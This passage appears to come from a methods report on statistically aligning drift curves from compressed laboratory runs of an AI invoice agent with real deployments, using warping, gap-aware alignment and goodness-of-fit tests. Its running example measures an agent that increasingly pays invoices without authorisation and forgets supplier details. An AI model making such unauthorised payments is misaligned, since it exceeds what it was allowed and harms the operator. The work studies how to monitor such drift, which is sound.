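| 150 | 0.475 | 0.551 | 0.519 |

The analyst would choose the flexible warp because it is much more accurate on every held-out day. But B may be a process without a ceiling. In that case the warp is wrong, because it has treated a real mismatch between the processes as a difference in timing, and this has improved its score on the held-out test.

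This is because the held-out points lie on the same curve as the others. B scores 0.190 on day 60 and 0.380 on day 120. Because the laboratory curve only rises, a warp that matches both days must predict a score between those two for day 90. That prediction will be fairly good whether the match reflects an uneven clock or a different kind of drift.

Holding out the end of the record is a harder test, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst matches B exactly up to day 120 and assumes the clock then keeps its latest rate, the prediction for day 180 is 0.507, while B reaches 0.570. With 100 invoices, that difference is about one standard error. Even a larger difference would be ambiguous, since the clock might have sped up again.

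Lasting habits can also hide overfitting. If an agent happens to form a habit in one run that raises its scores for two months, neighbouring checks will share the same error. A warp that bends to fit the habit will then predict the held-out checks well, even though the habit would not appear in another run of the same agent.

### Holding out a measure or an agent

A stronger check is to estimate the warp from one measure and test it on another. Suppose engineers also ask the invoice agent about its suppliers and record the share of details it remembers correctly. In the laboratory, this share follows

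z(s) = e^(−s/30),

so it falls from 1 to 0.135 over 60 sessions. The analyst fits the exact warp to B's unauthorised payments and uses it to predict the deployed agent's recall. If B's clock really was uneven, and both measures depend on that clock, the predictions will be right. If the clock ran evenly at three days per session, recall will follow z(t/3) instead.

| Deployment day | Recall predicted by the payment warp | Recall if the clock was even |
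|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 120 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 150 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 180 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On day 90 the two values differ by 0.28, which is about four standard errors with 100 questions in each record. The payment scores alone would not be enough to tell the explanations apart.

The analyst can make this comparison without estimating a warp. If one warp fits both measures, the two agents pass through the same combinations of scores in the same order, only at different times. Plotting recall against unauthorised payments should therefore give the same path for both agents. When the laboratory agent's payment score is 0.285, its recall is 0.65. If the deployed agent has a recall of 0.37 at the same payment score, the paths differ and no single warp can fit both measures.

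The second measure must be able to show that a warp is wrong. A flat measure can't, because it fits any warp. A measure that closely resembles the first is almost as useless. If the deployment lacks whatever made the laboratory agent's unauthorised payments level off, it probably also lacks whatever limited closely related breaches, such as skipping a second approval, so the same wrong warp would fit both. The best second measures have different causes from the first, but they are also the most likely to need a different warp.

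AgingBench is well suited to such tests. At each checkpoint, Zhu and colleagues ask the agent four kinds of question, which require it to look up a single fact, follow a chain of linked facts, give the current value of something that has changed, and count items mentioned in different sessions. Fixed rules score the answers, so differences between model judges don't affect the curves. If an operator asked a deployed agent the same kinds of question, an analyst could fit a warp to three of the resulting curves and test it on the fourth, leaving out each curve in turn.

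Testing the warp on another agent is less reliable. If every agent in the deployment lacks a ceiling, a warp that makes one fit will make the others fit too. The test is informative when the other agent's clock should differ in a known way.

For example, the company could start a fresh copy of the invoice agent on day 90. If B's clock sped up because the company became busier, the new agent would face the same heavy workload, go through 18.5 sessions' worth of drift by day 150, and reach a score of 0.36. If B's drift is instead a straight line, the new agent would repeat B's first 60 days and reach only 0.19. The gap of 0.17 is nearly three standard errors with 100 invoices for each agent.

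### Shared warps in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when an animal repeats a task and its brain responds a little earlier or later each time. In *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*, Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020) estimated a typical response for each neuron and a warp for each repetition. All the neurons share the warp, so it can't bend to fit the noise in any one of them. The researchers compared warps that only shift the response, warps that shift and stretch it, and warps with one or more knots. They also penalised the area between each warp and the no-warp line.

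The first test used 100 simulated trials that differed only by a shift and some noise. The shift-only model recovered the timing accurately. Allowing a stretch as well made the result slightly worse, and dynamic time warping produced a noisy average response and needlessly complicated warps. In a second simulation, the true warps had one knot, and testing on held-out data correctly selected the one-knot model.

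Their method holds out neurons and trials at the same time. They estimate the warps on every trial from about 73% of the neurons, and every neuron's typical response from about 73% of the trials. They then measure the error only on the remaining neurons in the remaining trials. They don't hold out scattered moments within a trial because errors at neighbouring moments may be related. They also tune the penalties separately for each type of warp before the final test, which makes the comparison fair to the simpler models.

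The best warp differed between experiments, but it was always simple:

| Recording | Best warp on held-out data | Effect of more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Mice smelling an odour, 30 neurons | Shift | No consistent gain from a stretch |
| Monkeys reaching for a target | Shift and stretch | No substantial gain from knots |
| Rats pressing a lever twice, 30 neurons | Shift | No gain from a stretch or knots |

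In the mice, a held-out neuron's average response explained 107% more of its variation, on average, after the researchers shifted the trials. The estimated shifts also closely tracked the moment when the mouse began to sniff, although the model received no breathing measurements. An agent's workload logs might provide similar outside evidence about the clock. The monkey data needed a stretch because the delay between seeing the target and moving varied, and a shift can't line up both events.

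Williams and colleagues also tried transferring warps between neurons' firing and the local field potential, a combined electrical signal from many cells. In one monkey, warps fitted to the neurons' firing also aligned the field potential. In the rats they didn't, and warps fitted to the field potential didn't align the firing either. The researchers inferred that the rhythm in the neurons' firing was separate from the one in the field potential.

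These results favour simple warps for noisy data, but they come from much more data than an operator would have. The rat experiment alone had 1,265 trials. Williams and colleagues also compared repetitions of one task in the same animals, so they had less reason to worry that the underlying processes differed.

Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, used the same software and chose a much more flexible warp. They recorded mice running along a virtual track for a reward that was sometimes missing. To compare trials with and without reward, they fitted five types of warp to the mice's running speed, from a simple shift to a warp with three knots. They used the three-knot warp for every session because it most often had the lowest error.

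That error was measured on the same speed data used to fit the warps. Each type of warp includes the simpler types as special cases, so the most flexible one should usually have the lowest error even if the true timing differences are simple. Running speed is smoother than the firing of single neurons and may have needed three knots, but this comparison can't show that it did. The result is therefore not evidence that drift records need flexible warps.

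Sosa and colleagues then applied the warps fitted to running speed to neural activity, which had not been used in the fitting. Some cells fired at a particular phase of the speed profile, while others fired at the same position relative to the reward, however fast the mouse was running. The same warp therefore aligned the activity of some cells but not others, which showed what each group was responding to.

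### When measures run on different clocks

The main objection to requiring a shared warp is that different kinds of drift may legitimately run at different speeds. Zhu and colleagues note that confusion between similar entries can grow even if no fact changes, so drift that builds up with history need not keep pace with drift that follows particular events. In worms, too, movement and survival did not stretch together.

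Suppose a supplier changes its bank details every two sessions in the laboratory and every 15 days in deployment. Over 180 days the deployed agent meets 12 changes, as many as the laboratory agent meets by session 24. The compression factor for mistakes caused by outdated details is 180/24 = 7.5. If forgetting depends on the amount of work, its factor may still be 3. A single warp for both would then fail, even though the laboratory had reproduced both mechanisms correctly.

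Williams and colleagues call their shared warp a restrictive assumption and suggest separate warps for different groups of neurons. But giving every measure its own free warp would bring back the original problem, because each rising or falling curve could fit exactly.

A compromise is to split each warp into two parts. *Latent Deformation Models for Multivariate Functional Data and Time Warping Separability* (2021) combines an internal clock for each individual with a time scale for each measure. In the notation of *Depth-based estimation for multivariate functional data with phase variability* (2026), the warp for individual i and measure j is

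gᵢⱼ(t) = ψⱼ(hᵢ(t)),

where hᵢ is the individual's clock and ψⱼ adjusts it for the measure. With six deployed agents and four measures, separate warps would require 24 functions, while this model needs only ten. The saving disappears with a single agent, where four measures would need five functions instead of four. The full model also assumes that every measure follows the same basic curve apart from timing and scale, which seems unlikely for rule-breaking and memory.

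For a single agent, the analyst could give each measure its own compression factor but require all the clocks to speed up and slow down together, so that hⱼ(t) = H(t)/cⱼ. Forgetting could then run at three days per session and another kind of drift at five, while a busy month would speed up both by the same proportion. This constraint would not suit a measure of outdated bank details if suppliers change their details at a steady rate however busy the agent is.

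If a shared warp fails by more than noise can explain, either compression has changed the timing of the measures differently or a flexible warp has hidden a real mismatch in at least one of them. In both cases, no single compression factor describes the whole run. The laboratory agent also never shows some of the combinations of scores seen in the deployed agent, so the run is a poor guide to problems that depend on two kinds of drift at once. For example, an agent that has forgotten its suppliers and also pays without asking is more dangerous than one with either fault alone.

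Logs can help tell the two explanations apart. If forgetting follows the number of invoices and outdated answers follow the number of changed details, two independent counts account for the two clocks. If a measure fits only when its clock speeds up twentyfold, and nothing in the logs sped up nearly that much, the warp has more likely absorbed a mismatch.

A new laboratory run can also test this explanation. In the example with the bank details, one session corresponds to three days of deployment, so a run with one change every five sessions would match the deployment's 15-day interval. If different clocks were the only problem, a single warp should then fit both measures. If no single warp fits both, the schedule of changes was not the whole explanation.

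## Alignments that can leave stretches unmatched

Every warp considered so far, however tightly limited, matches each day of the deployment to some moment in the laboratory run, but sometimes no suitable moment exists. Suppose deployment B, the straight line in the invoice example, keeps rising after day 180 and reaches 0.86 on day 270. The laboratory curve stops at 0.570, so the last three monthly checks have no counterpart in it. Dynamic time warping would still pair all three with session 60. An alignment would be more useful to an operator if it marked those months as beyond anything the laboratory run had reproduced.

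Forcing the ends to match can also give the wrong compression factor. In *Shape Analysis of Functional Data with Elastic Partial Matching*, Bryner and Srivastava (2021) compare two similar curves, one that lasts two units of time but breaks off early and one that completes the shape in one unit. Stretching the complete curve twofold matches the ends but lines up the wrong features, while stretching it threefold lines up the right features and leaves its last third unmatched. Their method estimates the overall stretch and the finer warping together. *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data* similarly lets the start or end of a warp vary when a record doesn't cover the whole process.

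Free ends don't help when the unmatched stretch is in the middle. If an operator tries a different model for a month and then switches back, that month may not resemble any part of the laboratory run, even though the months before and after it do.

### What a gap costs

An alignment can skip a check anywhere in a record if the algorithm adds a penalty for skipping. *Drop-DTW* (Dvornik, Hadji and colleagues, 2021) does this for instructional videos, where someone making a latte may spend much of the time talking. The algorithm fills in a table much as dynamic time warping does, but at each step it can also leave a point unmatched for a set penalty. It drops most of the record if this penalty is too low and nothing if the penalty is too high.

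The table shows the effect on deployment B, extended to day 270, with a check every 30 days. The penalty for matching two checks is the difference between their scores, and there is no penalty for stretching.

| Cost of each unmatched check | Deployment days unmatched | Laboratory sessions unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | None | None |
| 0.10 | 240, 270 | None |
| 0.05 | 30, 210, 240, 270 | None |
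| 0.02 | 30, 60, 90, 210, 240, 270 | 10, 40 |

A skip penalty of 0.10 gives a sensible result for the end of the record. At 0.05, day 30 is also left unmatched, but only because the laboratory has no check between sessions 0 and 10. At 0.02, nearly half of the 17 checks have no match.

Dvornik and colleagues suggest setting the penalty for leaving a point unmatched at a chosen percentile of all pairwise differences, which lets the analyst build in a guess about how much of the record is irrelevant. With drift records, that share is usually what the analyst wants to find out, so the noise in the scores is a better guide. With 100 invoices per check, two agents with the same underlying rate differ by more than 0.10 about one time in eight, so a penalty of 0.10 may create some false gaps.

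Removing odd-looking checks before aligning the rest can discard an important point by mistake, and, as Dvornik and colleagues point out, the alignment step can't bring it back.

### Five states for a pair of records

Biologists who grow human cells in a dish have a problem much like checking a compressed run. They want to know whether the cells develop as they would in the body and, if not, at what stage the two processes diverge. *Gene-level alignment of single-cell trajectories* (Sumanaweera, Suo and colleagues, 2024) presents Genes2Genes, a method for this comparison that aligns the activity of one gene at a time. The time axis is usually pseudotime, an estimate of how far each cell has developed, based on which genes are active in it.

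Genes2Genes labels each step of an alignment with one of five states. If the laboratory run takes the place of the dish and the deployment that of the body, they are:

- M, match: one deployment check matches one laboratory check.
- V, a stretch: one deployment check matches several laboratory checks.
- W, a stretch the other way: several deployment checks match one laboratory check.
- I, insertion: a laboratory check has no counterpart in the deployment.
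- D, deletion: a deployment check has no counterpart in the laboratory.

A compressed run that never reached the late stage of a deployment should therefore give a string of letters ending in a row of Ds. The web page for Teichlab's *Genes2Genes* shows such a string for the gene JUNB in developing immune cells: IIIIIDMMMMMMMMIDDDDD. The cells in the dish begin with stages that the body's record lacks, the two records match in the middle, and the body's last stages have no counterpart in the dish. Eight of the 20 letters are matches, so the similarity is 40%.

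### One distribution or two

Genes2Genes decides whether two time points match by comparing the lengths of two descriptions of the data, a criterion called minimum message length. Encoding something with probability p takes −ln p nits of information, so a model that makes the data more probable gives a shorter description. The total length also includes the description of the model itself.

If the time points match, one bell curve should describe the values at both. If they don't, each needs its own. Two curves fit more closely, but describing the second takes extra nits. The cost of matching laboratory point i with deployment point j is

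C(i,j) = (length with one curve − length with two curves) / number of values.

The "match" description uses one record's curve for both records, and the method averages the results of using each record's curve in turn. When both sets of values have the same spread and their means are d standard deviations apart, sharing a curve adds about d²/4 nits per value. With 50 values at each point and the published settings, describing one curve instead of two saves about 0.06 nits per value. The two descriptions are therefore equally long when the means are about half a standard deviation apart. Points with equal means can also fail to match if their spreads differ enough.

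Each move between states also adds a penalty, equal to −ln of the move's probability. After a match, another match has probability 0.99 and adds 0.01 nits. The other four states share the remaining 1%, with insertions and deletions equally likely, so opening a gap adds at least 5.3 nits. Extending an insertion or a deletion adds 2.3 nits per point, and returning to a match adds 0.4. Because the penalty for opening a gap is larger than the penalty for extending one, the method tends to produce a single long gap rather than several scattered ones, which suits trajectories where a stage of development or drift is missing.

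The algorithm fills in five tables, one for each state. H_M(i,j) is the lowest total cost of aligning the records up to points i and j and ending in a match:

H_M(i,j) = C(i,j) + min over s of [H_s(i−1,j−1) − ln P(M|s)],

where s is the previous state and P(M|s) is the probability of moving from it to a match. A deletion advances only along the deployment record and has no matching cost:

H_D(i,j) = min over s of [H_s(i,j−1) − ln P(D|s)].

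An insertion does the same along the laboratory record. Each of the two stretches also advances along one record, but it includes C(i,j) because it still matches a point in one record to a point in the other. Tracing back from the final cell with the lowest total gives the string of letters.

With the published settings, the alignment opens a gap only where the records differ greatly. In a long gap, leaving one point in each record unmatched adds a penalty of about 4.6 nits. Matching those points adds a penalty of d²/4, where d is the difference between their means in standard deviations. This exceeds 4.6 only when the means are more than about four standard deviations apart.

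### Two methods, two sets of tests

The main alternative to Genes2Genes is *TrAGEDy* (Laidlaw, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), which runs dynamic time warping between several possible start and end points and picks the best path. It then removes any match whose dissimilarity is closer to the average for pairs off the path than to the average for pairs on it. It makes these cuts after the path is fixed, whereas Genes2Genes chooses matches and gaps together.

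Sumanaweera and colleagues compared the methods on 3,500 simulated pairs of records, 500 for each of seven patterns. Some pairs matched throughout, some started together and diverged, and others started apart and converged. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method aligned correctly. TrAGEDy has two modes, which differ in how they choose the ends of the path.

| Pattern | Genes2Genes | TrAGEDy, minimum mode | TrAGEDy, null mode |
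|---|---|---|---|
| Matching throughout | 98.6 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| Early divergence | 99.4 | 28.6 | 5.4 |
| Middle divergence | 99.8 | 95.9 | 88 |
| Late divergence | 100 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Early convergence | 99.2 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Middle convergence | 98.2 | 96.2 | 88 |
| Late convergence | 99.2 | 88.2 | 5.8 |

These figures are biased in favour of Genes2Genes, because Sumanaweera and colleagues had chosen its transition probabilities to minimise errors on the same simulation. They also kept only pairs that diverged clearly. TrAGEDy normally compares many genes at once by rank correlation, which is impossible with one gene, so it needed a different distance measure. The test is also limited as a guide to drift records, because both records in each simulated pair ran on the same clock. It therefore shows how well the method finds gaps, but not whether it can tell a gap from a difference in speed.

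Laidlaw and colleagues reached a different conclusion from their own simulations. In one, a cell line with a disabled gene went through only the first part of a normal process, much like a compressed run that stops early. TrAGEDy found the right stopping point, while Genes2Genes matched the shortened process to all of the normal one. Genes2Genes also matched the full length of two processes that differed only in the middle. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how Genes2Genes combines its alignments of single genes into an overall one.

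Both papers report that, when given two simulated processes with nothing in common, Genes2Genes left everything unmatched, while TrAGEDy still drew a path. TrAGEDy does warn the user when the typical mismatch along the path is high.

Each team's method did better in that team's own positive tests, so it is still unclear which is better. An analyst with drift records could remove part of a copy of a laboratory run, align the copy with the original, and check whether the chosen method leaves the removed part unmatched.

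### What the cells in the dish lacked

Sumanaweera and colleagues then used Genes2Genes to compare T cells (a type of immune cell) grown from stem cells in small artificial organs with developing T cells from human tissue. The comparison used 1,371 genes that control other genes. On average, 66% of each alignment matched, and most mismatches were at the beginning and end. The early mismatch was expected because the laboratory process starts with stem cells from an earlier stage than any cell in the tissue record.

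The late mismatch was more useful. In the last stage, many genes in a pathway that responds to TNF, a signalling protein, became more active in the body but not in the dish. The researchers therefore added TNF to the cultures between weeks 6 and 7. The distance between the average profiles of the laboratory and body cells fell by about 5%. This improvement is small and based on only 116 treated cells, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary. A direct comparison of the finished cells could also have pointed to TNF, but the alignment showed when the two processes diverged and therefore when to add it.

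The timing evidence is weaker than it would be for agents, whose deployment logs are dated. The tissue record had no usable dates, so Sumanaweera and colleagues made an initial estimate of each tissue cell's position in time from similar cells in the dish, whose sampling days they knew. This may have made the two timelines more similar before the alignment began.

### Distributions of agent behaviour

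Genes2Genes used thousands of cells to estimate how a gene's activity varied at each stage. A similar estimate for an agent record requires data from either several agents at the same stage or repeated tests of one agent. AgingBench's repeated timelines provide the first kind of data in the laboratory. Zhu and colleagues also have the agent answer each checkpoint's questions without changing its memory, so repeated tests don't disturb the drift they measure.

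A deployment usually has one agent, and testing it on more invoices doesn't measure how much other agents with the same set-up would vary. If the method used only the uncertainty from 100 invoices, it might therefore report a gap when the agent's history was just unusual.

The software also needs changing for small samples, because it draws 50 artificial values from each estimated bell curve, no matter how few cells went into the estimate. With five agents, a rough estimate would look as if it came from testing 50.

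Description length works with simple counts too. If every violation rate is equally likely beforehand, a record of k violations in n tests has length

ln[(n + 1) × C(n,k)],

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. To compare two checks, the analyst adds their separate lengths and compares the sum with the length for the pooled counts. Suppose the laboratory agent pays 30 of 100 large invoices without asking. If the deployed agent pays 40, the pooled description is shorter by 0.7 nits, which favours a match. If it pays 50, the separate descriptions are shorter by 2.4 nits.

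Genes2Genes divides the matching cost by the number of values before combining it with the gap costs. The analyst can't do the same with these lengths and the published gap costs, because even 0 violations in one record and 100 in the other would add less than 0.7 nits per invoice, so the algorithm would never open a gap. The analyst would have to use total lengths or choose new gap costs, preferably by testing them on laboratory runs known to match.

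Model replacements cause the same problem here as in registration, because Genes2Genes smooths each record before aligning it. Sumanaweera and colleagues warn that the smoothing goes wrong when no cells cover an abrupt change.

### Gaps don't expose deployment B

Allowing gaps shows where deployment B rises above the laboratory's ceiling, but not what happens before that. In the earlier table, with a gap penalty of 0.10, every check up to day 180 has a match, because B rises through the same scores as the laboratory curve and stretching alone can match them.

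Suppose that each extra check in a stretch adds a penalty of w, plus any difference in score, and each unmatched check adds a penalty of g. The algorithm will include an extra check in a stretch if w plus the difference in score is less than g. With frequent enough laboratory checks, B's differences in score shrink almost to zero, so the first six months match completely whenever w is less than g.

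If the penalty for stretching is at least as large as the penalty for a gap, stretching has no advantage over leaving points unmatched. With g = 0.05 and the seven checks up to day 180, the algorithm leaves days 30 and 90 and sessions 40 and 50 unmatched. B no longer passes as a complete match, but an agent that followed the laboratory process at an uneven pace could have identical scores, and it would fail too. The relative penalties for gaps and stretching therefore determine which explanation the alignment gives.

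Genes2Genes penalizes moving from a match to a stretch, but in tests on real cells it still used stretches in some places where it should have marked gaps. Sumanaweera and colleagues split a set of mouse pancreas cells in two and deleted the beginning of one half's record. When they deleted more than 20%, the method marked too little as missing. Gene activity was nearly constant in part of the deleted section, so the method matched those points by stretching a neighbouring one. TrAGEDy did the same. Similarly, if a deployment skips a long plateau in the laboratory run, the alignment may treat the plateau as a pause.

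Workload logs can help set the penalty for stretching, just as they can help set bounds on the local rate. The penalty could be low in months when the agent's workload changed and high in months when it stayed steady.

An analyst can also use the alignment only to find which parts correspond, then fit a simpler warp to those parts. *A global molecular code for birth order and neuronal identity in Drosophila* (2026) does this for developing nerve cells in fruit flies, fitting a straight line to the time bins that Genes2Genes matched. For an agent, the slope of a fitted line would give the compression factor, and the analyst could check how closely the matched pairs follow the line. The pairs in B's exact match would lie far from any straight line.

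## Testing the mismatch that remains

Fitting a warp seldom makes two noisy drift records agree exactly, so the analyst has to decide whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. The usual thresholds are too lenient because fitting the warp has already minimized the gap.

Suppose the operator checks a deployed agent six times, and let vᵢ be the variance that chance alone gives the score at check i. A standard measure of the total gap is

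G = Σ (yᵢ − x(h(tᵢ)))²/vᵢ.

If the two processes match and the analyst knows the warp in advance, G averages 6 and exceeds 12.6 in only 5% of cases. Estimating the compression factor c from the same six checks lowers the average to 5 and the 5% threshold to 11.1. With four fitted numbers, the threshold falls to 6.0. When a fixed stretch is fitted to deployment B, the straight line in the invoice example, with 100 invoices per check, the test detects the mismatch 57% of the time using the correct threshold of 11.1, but only 47% of the time using the known-warp threshold of 12.6. This gap widens as more numbers are fitted to the warp.

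The same problem affects any later analysis of aligned curves. Chabassier and colleagues criticise an earlier treatment-effect estimation method because it first aligns every curve to a common average. This biases the aligned curves and makes them depend on one another, and the method doesn't correct for either problem.

### Tests for a shift

Statisticians have solved the problem most fully for the simplest warp, which slides a curve along the time axis. Collier and Dalalyan (2011), in *Curve registration by nonparametric goodness-of-fit testing*, test whether two curves f and g satisfy

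f(t) = g(t + τ) + a

for some shift τ and some constant difference in height a. The alternative is that even the best shift leaves a squared distance of at least some positive amount ρ.

They write each curve as a sum of waves of increasing frequency. Sliding a curve leaves the size of each wave unchanged and alters only its phase, by an amount proportional to its frequency. Let Yⱼ and Zⱼ be the noisy measurements of wave j in the two records, written as complex numbers, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the noise levels. In its simplest form, with N waves, the statistic is

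Δ = min over τ of Σⱼ |Yⱼ − e^(−ijτ)Zⱼ|² / (2(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

If the curves match, 2Δ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, whatever their shape. With 20 waves, a 2Δ above 55.8 therefore counts as a mismatch. The formula doesn't subtract a degree of freedom for the fitted shift, because one fitted number hardly matters when N is large, though it matters a good deal with only six monthly checks.

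Collier and Dalalyan prove that, for sufficiently smooth curves, the test's false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level and its chance of detecting a real difference approaches 1 as the noise shrinks. In their simulations, a jagged difference had to be nearly ten times as large as a smooth one for the test to detect it equally often. A version for unknown noise levels performed as well only when the noise was about a third as large.

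Collier (2011), in *Minimax hypothesis testing for curve registration*, works out how small a difference any such test could find. Let σ be the noise level and s the smoothness of the curves. No test works reliably if the distance left after the best shift is much smaller than

σ^(4s/(4s+1)).

Collier's test does work once the distance exceeds a constant times

(σ²√(log(1/σ)))^(2s/(4s+1)),

which is the same apart from the logarithm. A second version achieves this without knowing s. For s = 1, the lower limit is proportional to σ^0.8. Testing four times as many invoices halves the noise but reduces the smallest detectable difference by only about 43%.

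Collier explains that the data don't always determine a shift, as with a flat curve, so the test can't estimate the shift and then treat it as known when comparing the aligned curves. It has to allow for every possible shift, and Collier suspects that this is why the logarithm appears.

### From a shift to a stretch or a free warp

Neither test fits drift records directly. Both treat the curves as periodic, so a violation rate that climbs from 0 to 0.570 would appear to drop back to 0 where the end of the record wraps around to the start. Collier proposes an extension to curves that are "shifted and dilated", but the formula only rescales the curves' heights and does not stretch or compress time.

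A fixed stretch becomes a shift on a logarithmic time axis, since log(t/c) = log t − log c, so a shift test for non-periodic curves is useful here. If two curves differ only by a shift, the distance between the points where they reach a given slope is the same for every slope. *Identifying shifts between two regression curves* (Dette, Dhar and Wu, 2019) tests for this by measuring how much that distance varies from slope to slope. The test ignores constant differences in height and allows errors at neighbouring times to be related. In simulations with 100 points per curve, a 5% test raised false alarms in about 6% of cases and detected two kinds of mismatch in 56% and 62% of cases. With 500 points, the detection rates rose to 78% and 82%. *Shift identification in time varying regression quantiles* (2020) extends the approach to quantiles, which would let an analyst compare the worst tenth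 of scores instead of the average.

The slope test also requires curves that bend in only one direction. On a logarithmic axis, the laboratory curve in the invoice example bends upwards until session 20 and downwards after that, so the test could handle only one part at a time. Also, few agent records have even 100 points.

In 1990, Härdle and Marron published a more general test of whether two curves are equal up to a transformation with a few unknown numbers, such as a fixed stretch. Dette and Neumeyer note that the test assumes both samples are measured at the same points. Laboratory and deployment measurements usually follow different schedules. Collier and Dalalyan add that the test comes with no result on power, the chance of detecting a real mismatch.

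*Statistical Inference for the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* (Duy and Takeuchi, 2022) provides a valid test for records matched point to point. It checks whether the distance between the two noise-free records exceeds a threshold set by the analyst. To account for the choice of alignment path, the test compares the observed distance only with distances from hypothetical noisy records that would have led to the same path.

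In an experiment with pairs of normal series, a test that ignored the choice of path raised false alarms about 80% of the time, while the corrected test did so 4% to 5% of the time. This uncorrected error is in the opposite direction from the one for G. The distance is a sum of absolute differences, so noise always adds to it, and a test that assumes the noise cancels out will often report mismatches where there are none. The corrected test also detected nearly 90% of abnormal computer-generated breathing signals.

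A valid p-value doesn't solve the problem of deployment B, because with frequent enough checks the distance between B and the laboratory curve really is close to zero after free warping, and there is nothing for the test to detect. No published test appears to cover the intermediate case, where the warp's local rate must stay within bounds.

### Simulating the fit

An analyst can fill that gap by simulation, using artificial pairs of records that match by construction:

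1. Fit the warp to the real pair and calculate G.
2. Move the deployment scores to laboratory time and fit one common curve to both records.
3. Generate an artificial laboratory record from the common curve and an artificial deployment record from the same curve under the fitted warp. Add realistic noise to both.
4. Fit a new warp to the artificial pair and calculate its G. Repeat every choice from the real analysis, including the smoothing, the penalty weights and the treatment of the ends.
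5. Do this 999 times and count the artificial pairs whose G is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (count + 1)/1,000.

If 30 of the artificial gaps are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.031. Refitting in step 4 is essential because it gives the artificial gaps the same advantage as the real one.

The artificial data must also come from a common curve, because resampling the two records separately would carry any real difference into the simulation and make a large gap look normal. Härdle and Mammen showed that standard resampling fails for a closely related statistic, the squared difference between a curve with a fixed formula and a freely smoothed one. Their alternative, the wild bootstrap, starts from the fitted curve and multiplies each point's own error by a random number that averages zero, so noisy parts of the record stay noisy in the simulation.

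The table gives the approximate chance that a 5% test of this kind would report a mismatch for each of the three invoice deployments. Each deployment has six monthly checks of 100 invoices. The analyst estimates c and leaves the laboratory end free, and the laboratory curve comes from enough runs to be treated as exact. The figures come from chi-squared approximations, which are less accurate for the last two columns.

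| Deployment | Fixed stretch | Rate may vary twofold either way | Free warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (same process) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B (straight line) | 57% | 6% | 5% |
| C (rises, then falls) | 99% | 70% | 55% |

Any mismatch reported for A is a false alarm. B is hard to distinguish from A once the rate can vary twofold, and impossible to distinguish under a free warp. Noisy scores from B might even fit better than those from A, because a free warp leaves a gap wherever the scores fall. Chance makes A's score fall from one check to the next about once per record on average, because A levels off, but only about once in three records for B, which keeps climbing.

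C remains detectable at every level, but a free warp that can pause lowers the chance of detecting it to just over 50%. With 400 invoices per check, that chance would be above 99%.

### Noise that lasts, and a single deployment

The simulation draws 100 invoices at random, which reproduces the error from limited testing but leaves out an agent's lasting habits. If these habits doubled the variance of every score, a fixed-stretch test that ignored them would report a mismatch for about 35% of deployments that match perfectly, even if the extra errors were independent from month to month. Allowing for the extra variance would bring false alarms back to 5% but lower the chance of detecting B from 57% to about 30%.

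Habits that last for months are a bigger problem because they make the errors at neighbouring checks correlated. A laboratory with 18 runs can reproduce this correlation by adding one run's whole pattern of deviations from the average to the common curve.

A single deployment record provides no such patterns. Duy and Takeuchi's method requires the variances and correlations of the noise in both records to be known or estimated from independent data. In their experiments, they estimated them from a separate set of normal series. An operator with one agent would have to assume that the deployment noise resembles the laboratory noise. An operator with several copies of the agent doing similar work could check this assumption.

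Another approach needs no model of the noise. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics*, Adams, Berman and colleagues (2025) rank a new curve among reference curves. They use about two thirds of the references to define what is normal and set the rest aside. If k of the n curves set aside are at least as unusual as the new one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 18 laboratory runs, 12 would define normal and six would be set aside, so the p-value could not fall below 1/7, or about 0.14. A p-value of 0.05 would require setting aside at least 19 curves, and therefore about 57 runs in total. The method also assumes that a matching deployment would vary in the same way as another laboratory run.

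The height distance that Adams and colleagues use is the square-root velocity distance, which is zero for deployment B after free warping. But they also define a distance for the warp itself. With both records rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

arccos ∫₀¹ √h′(t) dt,

which is 0 for a constant rate and can't exceed 1.57. The exact warp for B scores 0.40. If 19 laboratory runs in reserve all needed warps below 0.40, B's warp would be unusual at the 5% level even though its height distance is zero. That would show that B's timing is abnormal, but not why.

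### Records that should not match

The refitting simulation shows whether a gap is too large for a match, but negative controls are needed to tell whether a small gap is evidence of one. The analyst fits the same family of warps between the laboratory run and records that should not match it, then reports how many fit anyway. Collier and Dalalyan ran a similar check on photographs, comparing 10,000 pairs of points that showed the same spot in two images with 10,000 pairs in which one point was ten pixels off in each direction. Their test separated the two groups clearly at moderate noise, but at the highest noise level nearly 5% of the false pairs passed as true. The pair of unrelated processes that Genes2Genes left entirely unmatched was also a negative control.

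For the invoice agent, an analyst could invent five controls that go from 0 to 0.570 over 180 days, as the laboratory curve does over 60 sessions. One of them is deployment B. The S-shaped curve follows 0.570(3u² − 2u³) and the accelerating one follows 0.570u², where u is the fraction of the 180 days that has passed. The table shows roughly how often each control would pass the 5% test from the previous table with the same number of invoices. A true match would pass 95% of the time.

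| Control | Fixed stretch | Rate may vary twofold either way | Free warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (B) | 43% | 94% | 95% |
| S-shaped | 3% | 80% | 95% |
| Accelerating | 0% | 25% | 95% |
| Reaches 0.10 by day 150, then jumps | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Rises to 0.80 by day 90, then falls | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average (false-match rate) | 9% | 40% | 76% |

A true match is about ten times as likely as an average control to pass under a fixed stretch, so a pass is fairly good evidence of a match. The ratio is about 2.4 with a twofold bound and 1.25 with a free warp, where a pass is almost no evidence.

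These rates depend on the choice of controls. Adding more curves that rise and fall would make every method look better. Real records from another model or memory system are more convincing, but some are too easy to reject. If the laboratory curve ends at 62% accuracy, as it did with one memory system in AgingBench, a record from the system that ended at 2% is trivial to reject. Controls are most useful when they differ from the deployment only in the process, and rescaling their heights so that the end values agree can help with this.

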